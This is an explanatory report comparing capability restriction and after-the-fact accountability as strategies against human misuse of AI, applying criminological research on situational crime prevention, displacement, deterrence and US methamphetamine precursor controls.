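# Capability restriction versus after-the-fact accountability as strategies against AI misuse

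## The two strategies and how criminology describes them

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems can write text, produce images, find software flaws and propose new molecules, and people can also use each of these abilities to cause harm. Fraudsters use language models to draft their messages, and people use image generators to make sexual pictures of others without their consent. Companies and governments have two broad strategies for preventing such misuse. *Capability restriction* means making a harmful act impossible or harder before it happens by changing the model, its outputs or who may use it, as when a chatbot declines to write malware. *After-the-fact accountability* means finding and sanctioning those responsible once they have attempted or carried out the misuse, as when police trace and charge a person who got the malware anyway.

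Both strategies are much older than AI. People lock their doors, and courts punish burglars. Criminologists have studied how each affects crime for about fifty years, and most of their vocabulary also applies to AI misuse.

Anderljung and Hazell (2023), in *Protecting Society from AI Misuse*, define misuse as "the intentional use of AI to achieve harmful outcomes". This excludes harm caused by accidents, incompetence, or a system acting on its own. They concede that "harmful" is a value judgement, which makes the concept political, and they stick to cases that large parts of society would call harmful.

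One way to tell the two strategies apart is to ask whether a measure would still work if nobody ever found out who the user was. A refusal would, but a criminal statute would not.

### The Misuse Chain

In a paper written at the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation, Anderljung and Hazell divide any misuse into three stages, which they call the Misuse Chain. An offender first needs the capabilities to carry out the misuse. The misuse then causes harm, for instance when people see a fake video and believe it. Afterwards others respond by punishing the offender, compensating the victim or changing the rules.

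Anderljung and Hazell, in *Preventing Harms From AI Misuse*, a shorter companion piece, apply the whole chain to pornographic deepfakes (realistic fakes of a real person). The company behind an image generator can block sexual imagery and keep the model on its own servers so users cannot remove the block. If someone makes the image anyway, social media platforms can detect it and stop people sharing it. The person who made it can lose access to the tool and end up in court.

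"Capabilities" include the model, what a developer needs to build one (chips, data, know-how, skilled staff), and the things outside AI that an offender needs. For example, someone with a list of toxic molecules must still obtain the ingredients to poison anyone, and the export controls connected to the Chemical Weapons Convention apply mostly to chemicals and their precursors, much less to information. Similarly, an AI-written propaganda campaign needs social media accounts that look authentic.

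The measures that come up most often in debates about AI fit on the chain as follows.

| Measure | Place on the chain | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Refusals | Capabilities | Training makes the model decline a harmful request, or a separate filter (a classifier) blocks it |
| Data filtering | Capabilities | The developer removes harmful material before training, so the model is worse at the harmful task |
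| Verified access | Capabilities | Only users whose identity or purpose the provider has checked get a sensitive function |
| Logging | Set up at capabilities, used at response | The provider keeps a record of who asked for what |
| Tracing | Set up at capabilities, used at harm and response | A watermark or a database of outputs links a text or picture to a model or account |
| Bans | Response, then capabilities again | The provider closes the account of a user it has caught |
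| Prosecution | Response | A court punishes the user |
| Liability | Response | The law makes the user, the developer or an intermediary pay for the harm |

Several of these measures fit more than one stage. Logging and tracing don't stop misuse by themselves. In Anderljung and Hazell's terms, they "amend" the misuse to make later steps possible. For example, a provider could make its system's text traceable in case the police arrive with a warrant. Bans are also hard to classify. The 2023 paper lists loss of access among the capability measures, while the companion piece puts it under response. Both placements are defensible, since a ban punishes past misuse and makes further misuse harder. This report counts bans as accountability because a provider can only ban someone it has detected. Verified access counts as a restriction, though it also identifies everyone it lets in.

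A developer that expects to be held liable for harm has a reason to restrict its model beforehand. Responses to misuse can also lead to new restrictions. In 2019 a Harvard student used GPT-2, an early language model, to submit 1,001 comments to a public consultation on Idaho's Medicaid programme, and officials took them seriously until the student told them the comments were machine-generated. Partly as a result, the US government's portal for public comments added tests to screen out automated submissions.

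Measures at the middle stage, such as spam filters and platform takedowns, belong to neither strategy in its pure form because they don't change the model or punish anyone.

A later framework, in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024), divides the sequence at a different point. It has five stages: development, diffusion, use, initial harm and impact. The paper calls interventions in development or diffusion "capability-modifying" and interventions in the later stages adaptation. Anderljung and Hazell put punishment at the end of the sequence, where it occurs in time. Bernardi and colleagues put the threat of punishment before use, because they think it mainly affects a person who is still deciding whether to act. They borrow two terms from military strategy. On their account, "deterrence by denial", which makes the act hard to carry out, and "deterrence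 by punishment", which threatens a penalty for it, both act on that same decision.

### What restriction costs everyone else

Nearly every measure against misuse gets in the way of legitimate use. Anderljung and Hazell call this the Misuse-Use Tradeoff, and they expect it to be worse for measures near the start of the chain. A model asked for the most effective ways to break into a network usually cannot distinguish a criminal from a security professional, while a court examining a break-in afterwards has much more information. This is partly why societies mostly deal with deliberate wrongdoing by catching and punishing it, though there are many exceptions, such as controls on chemical precursors and software that stops commercial drones at the edge of restricted airspace.

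They express the tradeoff as a product of two ratios:

Value Ratio = (number of misuses ÷ number of uses) × (average harm of a misuse ÷ average value of a use)

Targetedness Ratio = (share of misuses caught ÷ share of legitimate uses caught) × (average effect on a caught misuse ÷ average effect on a caught use)

At one point the paper's prose inverts the Targetedness Ratio. This report follows the paper's equation, in which a higher number is better. Multiplying the ratios together gives the harm a measure prevents divided by the value it destroys, so a result above 1 favours the measure, ignoring running costs.

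Suppose a model has a million legitimate uses worth 1 each and a thousand misuses that do 100 of harm each. The Value Ratio is 0.1. A filter that blocks 90% of the misuses and 1% of the legitimate uses has a Targetedness Ratio of 90. The product is 9, which means the filter prevents nine times as much harm as the value it blocks. If there were only ten misuses, the same filter would score 0.09 and do about eleven times more damage than good, because it would block 10,000 legitimate uses to stop nine misuses. But if each of those ten misuses did 100,000 of harm, the score would be 90. The rarity of a misuse is therefore a reason not to filter for it, unless the misuse would be catastrophic.

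Real detectors can be far less precise than the one in this example. A classifier for AI-written text that OpenAI released in early 2023 caught 26% of AI text and wrongly flagged 9% of human writing, so it was less than three times as likely to flag AI text as human text.

Anderljung and Hazell conclude from this that three circumstances favour restricting a capability: measures at the later stages are not enough, the potential harm is large, either absolutely or compared with the benefits, and the restriction can leave legitimate users mostly unaffected. They do not require all three at once. Nuclear weapons are their example of later stages failing, since there is little defence against a detonation and nobody wants to rely on retaliation. Their example of harm outweighing benefit is an app whose only function is to undress people in photographs, where the bluntness of a restriction is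 not a drawback. Anderljung and Hazell say developers and policymakers should prefer later measures where those are enough.

The main objection to restriction is that it may not last. In 2020 the computing needed to train GPT-3, then OpenAI's leading language model, cost an estimated $4.6 million or more. Two years later another company claimed to offer the same performance for a tenth of that, and Bernardi and colleagues cite an estimate that by 2024, 29 organisations had trained 56 models with more computing power than GPT-3. A rule that covers everyone able to build a model of a given capability therefore covers more people every year. In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, the Princeton computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan argue that limits on what companies may release burden toolmakers for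 other people's wrongdoing. They add that such limits gain at most a few months, because models that anyone can download are only months behind the best closed ones. Toner, in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, accepts that catastrophic misuse is a serious worry but thinks a strict regime to stop the spread of capable models would be both ineffective and damaging to freedom.

These critics mostly want to make society harder to attack, by defending hospitals better and screening orders for synthetic DNA. This differs from punishing offenders, so their case against restriction is not necessarily a case for accountability. It also doesn't rule out restriction entirely. Kapoor and Narayanan themselves accept that testing models before release could give defenders time to prepare, and Anderljung and Hazell think it is worth reducing the number of people who can do harm, even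 if determined ones build their own model. Much of the disagreement is about how good the next-best tool is and how easily an offender can get it, a question criminologists have asked about locks since the 1970s.

### Situational crime prevention

Situational crime prevention means reducing crime by changing the immediate setting so that offending takes more effort, carries more risk or brings less reward. It grew out of work in the research unit of the Home Office, the British interior ministry, under Ronald Clarke among others. Clarke (2012), in *Opportunity makes the thief. Really?*, recalls that most criminologists at the time found it highly contentious because it aimed to reduce opportunities, not to change offenders' propensities. Critics said it would merely displace crime.

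Under Clarke's formal definition, which the textbook chapter *Situational measures and mechanisms* reproduces, situational measures target highly specific forms of crime and change the environment as systematically and permanently as possible. "Theft" is too broad a target, but the theft of armfuls of expensive clothes from shop racks is about right. The remedy may be as simple as alternating the direction of the coat hangers so that nobody can lift a whole row at once. A thief can still steal the clothes, since few situational measures make a crime impossible. They succeed if enough people decide the crime is no longer worth the trouble.

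Cornish and Clarke (2003), in *Opportunities, Precipitators and Criminal Decisions*, sort 25 such techniques under five headings, which serve as five levers:

- *Effort.* Steering locks, entry phones and controls on weapons all make the crime harder. Refusals and verified access pull this lever.
- *Risk.* Burglar alarms and red-light cameras raise the chance of getting caught, as does anything that reduces anonymity, such as an identity card on a taxi driver's dashboard.
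- *Reward.* An ink tag ruins the stolen dress. A platform that removes a fake picture before anyone sees it does much the same to the picture.
- *Provocation.* Football grounds keep rival fans in separate enclosures, and well-run taxi queues prevent fights. AI safeguards have little that corresponds to this.
- *Excuses.* A roadside display of a driver's speed makes it harder to plead ignorance. A message that a request breaks the provider's rules can work in the same way on a user who had not thought about it.

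The levers rest on a theory of how offenders decide, which Cornish and Clarke call the rational choice perspective. It assumes only that people who contemplate a crime take some account of risk, effort and reward, not that they survey all the options or care only about money. Their beliefs about these matter more than the facts. A study of property marking in three South Wales villages attributed the fall in burglary to the publicity around the scheme, which persuaded local burglars that their risk had gone up when it had not.

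The last two levers came later, in answer to the psychologist Richard Wortley, who argued that a situation can create the wish to offend as well as the chance. Cornish and Clarke accept this up to a point. Their standard offender, the "predatory" type, arrives ready to commit the crime and weighs only the practicalities. They add a "mundane" offender, who has scruples and needs an excuse, and a "provoked" one, whom the setting pushes into offending. They think the predatory type matters most for prevention, but admit that nobody knows how large the other groups are. For AI, the mix surely varies with the offence. A teenager who makes a fake nude of a classmate is probably closer to the mundane type than a ransomware gang is, and a warning screen that stops the teenager will not deter the gang.

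Some restrictions do not depend on the offender's choice. *Situational measures and mechanisms* summarises the argument of the criminologists Paul Ekblom and Nick Tilley, who treat removing an offender's resources as a separate mechanism. A burglar who cannot find a ladder cannot reach the window, however much they want to. Data filtering aims to work the same way, since a model that never learned a skill cannot help a user with it.

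*Modes of Prevention* (2026), from the British think tank the Police Foundation, regroups the techniques in a way that comes close to the two strategies compared here. It puts some under making crime "more difficult (or impossible)" and others under amplifying legal deterrence. It also extends the old heading of controlling tools and weapons to the online trade in ready-made ransomware and phishing kits, which let unskilled people commit crimes that would otherwise take skill.

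### Displacement and diffusion of benefits

If a measure blocks one route, the offender may take another. Criminologists call this displacement, and the Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's *Defining Displacement* lists five kinds, in which offenders change the time, place, target, method or type of crime. Some authors add a sixth, in which a new offender takes over from one who has been arrested or has given up. The Center calls that replacement, because displacement refers to what the same offender does next. A fraudster might change method by leaving a closely guarded chatbot for a model on a home computer, or change target by switching from banks to pensioners.

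Steering locks became compulsory on new cars in England in 1971. According to the figures in *Situational measures and mechanisms*, London recorded 192 thefts of new cars in 1969 and 47 in 1973. Thefts of older cars, which had no locks, rose from 725 to 871, so the total barely changed (917 and 918). That looks like almost complete displacement, though we can't tell from two years' figures how many cars thieves would have taken in 1973 without the locks.

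The same chapter gives a counterexample. When Britain replaced toxic coal gas in homes with natural gas, suicides by gas fell steeply and total suicides fell substantially too. Other methods remained available, but many people evidently did not turn to them.

Displacement can also change how much harm crime does without changing the number of crimes. The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing calls displacement benign if the new crime does less harm than the old one, as when robbers turn to petty theft, and malign if it does more.

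A measure can also reduce crime beyond the places or targets it covers, which is called diffusion of benefits. After the University of Surrey put cameras over three car parks, crime fell there and also in a fourth nearby that had none. This probably happens because offenders rarely know exactly where a measure stops. Similarly, an AI company known for reporting criminals might make people warier of misusing its competitors' systems. The full effect of a measure is the crime it prevents directly, plus any diffusion, minus any displacement. Research reviews discussed in the next section find that displacement is usually partial at most.

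Offenders may go elsewhere after a measure is introduced, which is called displacement. Adaptation is slower. Offenders learn to defeat the measure itself, which limits how long it keeps working. Car thieves learned to defeat steering locks over the years, but had much more trouble with the electronic immobilisers that came later.

### Deterrence, and where the strategies overlap

Deterrence prevents crime through fear of sanctions. *Five Things About Deterrence* (2016), from NIJ, the research agency of the US Department of Justice, describes it as a theory of choice in which people weigh the benefits and drawbacks of crime. Situational prevention takes the same view of the offender. In *Deterrence*, the criminologist Nagin divides deterrence into certainty, severity and immediacy. Certainty is the probability of a legal sanction if one commits the crime, severity is how onerous the sanction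 is, and immediacy is how soon punishment follows the crime. Researchers know least about immediacy, partly because it is hard to measure. Nagin reads the evidence as showing that certainty, specifically the certainty of getting caught, deters crime far more than severity does.

The certainty of punishment is the probability that someone catches the offender, a prosecutor brings charges, a court convicts, and the conviction leads to a sanction. If each of those four steps succeeded half the time, one offence in sixteen would end in punishment. With AI, the first step has several parts, since the provider must notice the misuse, link it to a real person (attribution) and decide to tell the police (referral). If any one of these almost never happens, the certainty of punishment is close to zero.

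Accountability can also prevent crime without deterring anyone. A burglar cannot break into homes while in prison, an effect criminologists call incapacitation. An account ban is a weak form of incapacitation because the user may be able to open another account.

Nagin distinguishes between police officers who act as "apprehension agents", hunting for a culprit after a crime, and those who act as "sentinels", whose visible presence stops the crime from happening. He thinks sentinels produce most of the deterrence that policing achieves. Logging can serve either purpose. If users don't know about a log, it only helps to find the culprit. If the provider announces it on the sign-up page, it also raises the risk that a would-be offender perceives, which makes it a situational measure as much as an accountability measure. Cornish and Clarke's table lists both "reduce anonymity" and "strengthen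 formal surveillance" under risk. Situational prevention therefore overlaps a great deal with capability restriction but is not the same thing.

Providers who want monitoring to both detect and deter misuse face a conflict. Anderljung and Hazell observe that detection often works best when few people know its details, or even that it exists, just as a speed camera catches fewer drivers once they know where it is. But monitoring can't deter people who don't know about it. The usual compromise is to publicise the monitoring and keep its methods secret. Even then, deterrence may depend on enforcement. The Police Foundation doubts that cameras and security guards keep their full effect once offenders conclude that they will face no consequences, and the same doubt applies to logs that police never request.

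### A simple model of the offender's choice

A small model makes it possible to compare the strategies on the same scale. An offender can choose among several routes to a goal, each with a different tool. Every route gets a score:

score = qB − C − pS

Here q is the chance of success, B the gain from success, C the money and effort required, p the chance of sanction and S the size of the sanction. The offender takes the route with the highest score, or does nothing if no score is above zero.

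The numbers here are invented. Let B and S both be 100. One route is a hosted model, which runs on the developer's servers, with q = 0.5, C = 10 and p = 0.1. It scores 50 − 10 − 10 = 30. The other is a substitute, another tool that gives the offender much of what the hosted model would. It is less capable, harder to set up and almost untraceable, so q = 0.3, C = 15 and p = 0.01. It scores 30 − 15 − 1 = 14, so the offender uses the hosted model. The developer can respond with restriction, which raises C on the hosted model to 40, or with accountability, which raises its p to 0.4.

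| Offender and measure | Hosted model | Substitute | Choice | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fears punishment (S = 100), no measure | 30 | 14 | Hosted model | 0.5 |
| Fears punishment, restriction | 0 | 14 | Substitute | 0.3 |
| Fears punishment, accountability | 0 | 14 | Substitute | 0.3 |
| Indifferent to punishment (S = 0), no measure | 40 | 15 | Hosted model | 0.5 |
| Indifferent to punishment, restriction | 10 | 15 | Substitute | 0.3 |
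| Indifferent to punishment, accountability | 40 | 15 | Hosted model | 0.5 |

The two measures have the same effect on an offender who fears punishment. Each makes the offender switch to the substitute, which lowers the chance of success from 0.5 to 0.3. If the offender is indifferent to punishment, restriction still forces the switch, but accountability has no effect unless the provider also closes the account, which works as a restriction.

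A less motivated person, who would gain only 50, scores 5 on the hosted model and −1 on the substitute. Either measure lowers the hosted model's score to −25, so both options now score below zero and this person gives up. The same safeguard can displace committed offenders and stop casual ones, so how much displacement a study finds will depend on who was offending before the safeguard.

The fall from 0.5 to 0.3 is not guaranteed either. If the substitute is instead a tool that works better but is laborious to set up, with q = 0.6 and C = 45, it still scores 14. An offender who would otherwise never have bothered with this tool now uses it and succeeds more often than before. A developer who counts only what happens on its own servers would record this malign displacement as a success.

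One known fault of the formula is that it treats certainty and severity as interchangeable. Quadrupling the sanction raises pS on the hosted model from 10 to 40, and so does quadrupling the chance of receiving it. If Nagin is right about certainty, real offenders respond much more to the higher chance of being sanctioned, so the formula overstates how useful long sentences are.

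## What studies of crime prevention and punishment have found

Criminologists have tested both displacement and deterrence many times, mostly on burglary, street crime and drugs. Their results are more favorable to situational prevention than its early critics expected, and suggest that the risk of getting caught deters people more than long prison sentences do. It is less clear how much of this applies to software.

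### How often crime moves

Guerette (2009), in *Pull, Push, and Expansion of Situational Crime Prevention Evaluation*, reviewed 206 published evaluations of situational prevention and found that evaluators had judged the measure effective in 75% of them. That figure probably overstates how well the approach works, since people are less keen to write up schemes that failed, and it doesn't show whether the crime moved elsewhere.

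Guerette and Bowers (2009), in *Assessing the Extent of Crime Displacement and Diffusion of Benefits*, found 102 evaluations in which they could check for displacement or diffusion. An evaluation often allowed several checks, such as one for crime in the next street and another for crime at other hours, so they had 574 observations in total. Displacement showed up in 26% of the observations and diffusion in 27%.

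These percentages are shares of observations, not of crimes. Two reviewers independently recorded whether each observation was "consistent with" displacement or diffusion, under the coding rules in the Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's *Appendix A*. A rise in burglary in a nearby area could count as displacement whether it involved five burglaries or fifty, and whether or not the same burglars were responsible. Many of the evaluations also had designs too weak to establish whether displacement or diffusion had occurred.

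For 13 of the studies, Guerette and Bowers had enough data to weigh displacement against the gain. They used a measure called the weighted displacement quotient, which compares the change in a nearby area with the change in the treated area:

Quotient = change in (N ÷ C) ÷ change in (T ÷ C)

T is the number of crimes in the treated area, N the number nearby, and C the number in a control area far enough away to be unaffected. Dividing by C removes any general trend in crime. Suppose burglaries fall from 100 to 60 in the treated area, rise from 100 to 110 nearby, and stay at 1,000 in the control area. N ÷ C rises by 0.01 and T ÷ C falls by 0.04, so the quotient is 0.01 ÷ −0.04 = −0.25, which means displacement offset a quarter of the gain. If the scheme works, a positive quotient indicates diffusion, and a quotient below −1 means displacement wiped out the gain. In the 13 studies, displacement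 was only partial where it occurred, and diffusion was slightly more common.

Later reviews looked at other kinds of measure. *Spatial Displacement And Diffusion Of Benefits Among Geographically Focused Policing Initiatives* (Bowers, Johnson and colleagues, 2011) covered local police operations such as crackdowns. One objection to all such work is that crime may move beyond the surrounding streets where researchers look for it. *Displacement of crime and diffusion of crime control benefits* (2014) partly addresses this by reviewing interventions in medium-sized and large areas. The most recent of these reviews, from CREST, a British centre for research on security threats, covers studies published by March 2021 on any intervention meant to deter crime.

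| Review | Evidence | Displacement | Diffusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guerette and Bowers | 574 observations from 102 evaluations | 26% of observations | 27% of observations |
| Bowers and colleagues | 44 studies, 16 of them pooled | No significant change nearby | A trend in this direction, not significant |
| *Displacement of crime and diffusion of crime control benefits* | 43 studies, 20 of them pooled | Not significant | Not significant |
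| CREST | 69 studies on displacement, 33 on diffusion | 38 of 69 studies | 30 of 33 studies |

CREST's 55% (38 of 69) is compatible with the 26% in the first row, mainly because CREST counts studies and Guerette and Bowers count observations, of which they had between five and six per evaluation. If each observation had an independent 26% chance of showing displacement, about 80% of evaluations would show it at least once. Observations from the same scheme are not independent, because a scheme that pushes crime next door will often show it on several checks. The real share must therefore be lower than 80%, but it could easily be 55%.

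The two reviews also cover different measures. Guerette and Bowers left out targeted police tactics, which CREST included. Half of the 28 studies in which CREST found crime moving to another place involved surveillance, mostly police patrols. A study with any sign of displacement also counts towards CREST's 38, even if the scheme prevented far more crime than it moved. Neither percentage measures the net effect. The pooled analyses come closer, and they show crime falling in the treated areas with no significant change nearby.

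CREST concludes that diffusion is more likely than displacement, because 91% of the studies that looked for diffusion found it. This conclusion seems too strong, since fewer than half as many studies looked for diffusion as for displacement, and researchers may be more inclined to look for diffusion when they have already noticed crime falling in nearby areas.

Offenders who are blocked from one target often don't move to another. When Bennett and Wright interviewed burglars for a book published in 1984, only 43% said they would look for another target if something stopped them. Some took being stopped as a sign of bad luck and gave up for the day. Offenders also tend to commit crimes near home or along routes they know. Elsewhere they have to find new targets and guess at the risks, and many crimes aren't worth that trouble.

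Nearly all of this evidence concerns movement from place to place, and the results for other kinds of displacement are less reassuring. Guerette and Bowers found displacement in 23% of checks for changes of place, 33% of checks for changes of target and 36% of checks for changes of timing. Evaluators seldom made the last two kinds of check, so those figures rest on much less data. There were 49 observations on changes of method, mostly from evaluations whose designs could not measure such changes reliably. In one better study, of a scheme that blocked access to the backs of houses, burglars increasingly came in at the front instead, though not immediately, and crime in the area still fell substantially.

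According to CREST's review, port employees became involved in cocaine trafficking after the port of Rotterdam tightened its security. They bypassed checks for organised criminals or supplied them with access cards. Keeping outsiders out makes insiders more valuable to criminals, which is also a risk for verified access to AI.

### Methamphetamine: a restriction with substitutes

US controls on the ingredients of methamphetamine, a synthetic stimulant, are a useful test of what restriction can do when a substitute exists. A drug user who loses one supplier only needs to get the same drug from someone else. A person refused by a chatbot is closer to that position than to that of a burglar who finds a locked door and needs a different house.

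American methamphetamine producers in the 1990s relied on ephedrine and pseudoephedrine, which are also used in cold medicines. Relatively few companies made these chemicals because the industrial process is complex. In mid-1995 the government cut off a large part of the illegal supply by acting against the suppliers. *The War on Drugs* (Dobkin and Nicosia, 2009) found that the price of methamphetamine then tripled and its purity fell from 90% to 20%. Hospital admissions related to amphetamines fell by 50%, admissions for treatment by 35%, and methamphetamine use among people under arrest by 55%.

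The price returned to its old level within four months, and purity, admissions and arrests were close to their old levels within eighteen. Property and violent crime had not fallen substantially even at the height of the shortage. Dobkin and Nicosia still call this possibly the greatest success of the Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA) in disrupting the supply of a major drug, in a passage that the security specialist Adam Shostack quotes in *It's hard to change a market*. They attribute the success to the concentration of suppliers and doubt that anyone could repeat it with cocaine or heroin.

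*Are Supply-Side Drug Control Efforts Effective?* (Dobkin, Nicosia and Weinberg, 2013) recounts how producers adapted to successive rules. A 1988 federal law covered the chemicals as bulk powder but not as tablets. Congress restricted ephedrine tablets in 1993, and in 1996 and 2000 it limited larger sales of other products, with an exception for blister packs. Each time, producers switched to whatever was still unregulated, and many ended up buying ordinary cold medicine.

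Between 2004 and 2006, 35 states restricted that source too. They limited how much a customer could buy and made shops keep the medicines behind the counter or in a locked cabinet. Most also required buyers to show identification, and 24 required a logbook of sales. A federal law extended similar rules to the whole country in 2006, with a limit of 9 grams in 30 days. The laws combined a restriction with something like verified access and logging.

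In testimony to the US Senate Finance Committee in 2007, an official credited the federal law and its state predecessors with a 41% drop in the number of methamphetamine labs in a single year. But the number had started falling in early 2004, before most of the states acted. To account for this earlier decline, Dobkin and colleagues compared states that already had a law with states that did not, month by month, allowing for each state's own trend. They estimated that the laws reduced lab discoveries by 36%, or about five a month in a state that had averaged fourteen. Medium-sized labs declined the most. The estimated fall for the largest labs was smaller and not statistically significant, so production capacity fell less, by about 26%.

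The actual number of labs may have fallen slightly more than the number discovered. Some police departments used the logbooks to visit people who bought cold medicine suspiciously often, which may have helped them find a larger share of the labs.

The laws seem to have had little effect on users. The estimated change in price was less than $3 a gram in either direction, on an average of $49, and purity if anything rose slightly. Neither drug arrests nor the share of positive results in workplace and hospital drug tests fell detectably. According to DEA estimates for 2004, labs below the largest size supplied only about 35% of the methamphetamine that Americans used. Seizures at the south-western border suggested that most of the rest came from Mexico, so a substitute was already on sale when the laws took effect. The 2014 version of the study, by Dobkin, Nicosia and Weinberg, adds that producers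 bought ingredients in neighbouring states without such laws but did not systematically move their labs there. The economists infer that production shifted across the national border.

The laws still did some good by reducing the number of methamphetamine labs, which catch fire and contaminate the places around them. But an official who looked only at labs would have concluded that the laws were reducing the country's methamphetamine problem, when consumption had not measurably changed.

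Mexico then restricted precursor chemicals too. A US National Drug Intelligence Center assessment, reproduced by Drug Policy Facts, credited these restrictions with reducing the flow of methamphetamine to the United States in 2007 and the first half of 2008. Producers later stopped needing the restricted chemicals. The DEA's *CY 2022 Methamphetamine Profiling Program Report* (2025) covers 1,016 samples from seizures within the United States in 2022. Their average purity was 96.6%, and 99.6% of those from the second half of the year were made from a different precursor. The samples do not represent the whole market, but Caulkins (2025), in *Comment to the United States Sentencing Commission Public Hearing on Methamphetamine*, also reports average purity above 90% at every level of the trade, along with very low prices. Methamphetamine sold by the pound cost about $3.90 a gram, compared with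 $28.91 for cocaine.

It is unclear whether this was malign displacement. *Potency-Enhancing Synthetics in the Drug Overdose Epidemic* reports that deaths from overdoses of stimulants in this class rose by 625% between 2012 and 2019, and users interviewed for it described the Mexican product as better and cheaper than what it replaced. But the Mexican supply was already large before the pharmacy laws, and nobody can say how much smaller it would have been without them. The claim that the laws reduced use needs similar caution. *Evaluation of Amphetamine-Related Hospitalizations and Associated Clinical Outcomes and Costs* dates a decline in amphetamine use to the mid-2000s, as the restrictions came in, but the comparison between states gives no sign that the pharmacy laws caused it.

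Restricting the drug's ingredients made it scarce in 1995 but not in 2004, mostly because the lost supply was easier to replace the second time. In 1995 the government removed an ingredient that most producers needed and few companies supplied, and the market took months to replace it. The 2004 pharmacy laws closed a source that accounted for a minority of the supply, and larger producers elsewhere could make up the loss.

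### Certainty, severity and speed

US methamphetamine sentencing also offers some evidence on punishment. Under federal guidelines, a dealer with pure or nearly pure methamphetamine faces the same sentence as one with ten times as much of a mixture. Caulkins, who studies drug markets, points out that this should have pushed dealers towards weaker products, but purity rose. In the Sentencing Commission's sample, it averaged 91.3% among street dealers, only slightly below the 95.2% among high-level suppliers. The evidence is limited because there is no comparison group and some dealers may not have known the rule, but there is little sign that the harsher sentences affected the market.

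This fits Nagin's reading of the wider literature, that the certainty of being caught deters crime far more than the severity of the punishment. One possible explanation is that much of the harm of being caught comes from outside the court. An arrest brings censure from other people whether the sentence is one year or three. According to NIJ, even draconian punishment is an ineffective deterrent if criminals see only a slim chance of being caught. NIJ also reports no evidence that harsher prison terms make offenders less likely to reoffend, and some evidence that prison makes them more likely to.

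Even in theory, it is unclear whether faster punishment deters more. People would rather pay a fine later than sooner, so a quick fine should deter more than a slow one. But Nagin notes that a person can rationally want to get a prison sentence over with, in which case delay could make the sentence a stronger deterrent.

These studies usually treat the certainty, severity and speed of punishment separately. The criminologist Dan Mears and a co-author argue in *Getting Deterrence Right* (Cambridge Blog, 2025) that this is a basic mistake in most of the research, because the three interact. In the simple model of the offender's choice, the expected punishment is pS, the chance of a sanction multiplied by its size. Doubling S from 100 to 200 adds 1 to the expected punishment if p is 0.01, but 40 if p is 0.4. So a study of longer sentences for a crime that the police rarely solve will find almost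 no effect, even if offenders care a great deal about sentence length. The weak results for severity may partly reflect low certainty, in which case harsher penalties would deter more crime where detection is already good.

Deterrence effects of any kind are often modest. In a 2006 meta-analysis of 40 studies, *The Empirical Status of Deterrence Theory*, Pratt, Cullen and colleagues found that people who thought punishment was more certain offended somewhat less. The link was considerably weaker in studies that also accounted for other influences, such as having friends who break the law.

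Some of the better evidence that the certainty of being caught deters crime comes from measures that make offenders easier to identify. Denmark began taking DNA from people charged with felonies, and Washington Monthly, discussing the work of the economist Jennifer Doleac, reports that this cut their later rate of conviction by 42%. Offending may have fallen even more, because having DNA on file makes reoffenders easier to convict, which by itself would raise the conviction rate. The reduction did not require longer sentences. This is probably the best argument in the criminological literature for logging and tracing AI misuse, because it suggests that records can prevent offences as well as help solve them.

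*Perceptual Deterrence* (Tyler, 2024), a review for policymakers, concludes that the threat of sanctions can and often does shape behaviour, and gives the most weight to how likely people think they are to be punished. For *The Missing Link in General Deterrence Research* (2005), Kleck and colleagues surveyed residents of 54 large American counties and found essentially no relationship between their guesses about local punishment and the actual levels. If this is typical, a city that doubles its arrest rate without publicising it may get little extra deterrence.

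Focused deterrence programmes try to close this gap by telling likely offenders about the risk in person. The best-known began in Boston in the 1990s. Police, prosecutors and community workers met members of violent gangs, warned them that any further shooting would lead to every available sanction against the whole group, and offered help to those who wanted to leave. Braga, Weisburd and Turchan reviewed 24 evaluations in 2018 and found a moderate reduction in crime on average. None of the evaluations was a randomised trial, and the more rigorous ones found smaller effects. CREST's review includes a case in which shootings also fell among gangs that an outreach programme had not targeted, so the threat may spread by word of mouth. The approach depends on the police knowing who the likely offenders are.

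### How far this carries over to AI

Displacement is probably easier with software than on the street. In most of the studies above, distance limits displacement. A burglar who tries a new neighbourhood has to travel there and learn its risks, whereas someone refused by one chatbot can open another in a new browser tab.

Switching has other drawbacks that will stop some people, though. The substitute may be worse or require skills the user lacks, and a tool bought from other criminals may be a scam. Bennett and Wright's interviews suggest that even practised burglars often give up when something gets in their way, and someone who types a harmful request on impulse has usually put in much less effort than a burglar. This fits the simple model, in which a safeguard stops casual offenders and displaces committed ones, though more of the committed will probably switch than the street studies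 would suggest. Switching AI models is also a change of method, the kind of displacement that evaluators have measured least well, so the 26% figure should not be used as an estimate for AI misuse.

The methamphetamine case is a closer parallel. It suggests that a restriction works best while only a few suppliers control something everyone needs, which roughly describes a new AI capability that only one or two companies can offer. It also suggests that the benefit is temporary. If Kapoor and Narayanan are right that downloadable models are only months behind the best closed ones, the delay is about as long as the one in 1995. That delay can still be valuable if defenders use it.

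But the comparison has an important limit, because producers must keep making methamphetamine and moving it past the police. The authorities therefore get repeated chances to interrupt the supply, and shortages can recur. A model file costs almost nothing to copy, so once enough people have downloaded it, no later control on its developer will make it scarce again.

Displacement is also harder to measure for AI misuse than for burglary. A criminologist can count burglaries in the next street, but an AI company that refuses a request or closes an account can't see what the user then does on somebody else's system or on their own computer. Like the number of methamphetamine labs, the number of refusals or bans can show that a measure is having some effect on the restricted route, but not whether harm has gone down. To find that out, researchers would need to measure the harm itself, such as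 fraud losses or reports of fake nudes, and ideally compare places or periods with and without the safeguard, as Dobkin and colleagues did with the pharmacy laws.

Averages are also less useful for judging the most harmful kinds of misuse. A scheme that prevents 40 burglaries and displaces 10 is a clear success, and the same arithmetic works for AI-written spam or phishing emails. It doesn't work for a misuse that could kill thousands of people, where the few offenders who persist account for nearly all the expected harm. Reviews of ordinary crime contain little information about those people, so evidence that displacement is usually partial provides only limited reassurance about such misuse. That evidence doesn't count against restriction either, since even a modest reduction in the number who succeed could prevent a lot of harm.

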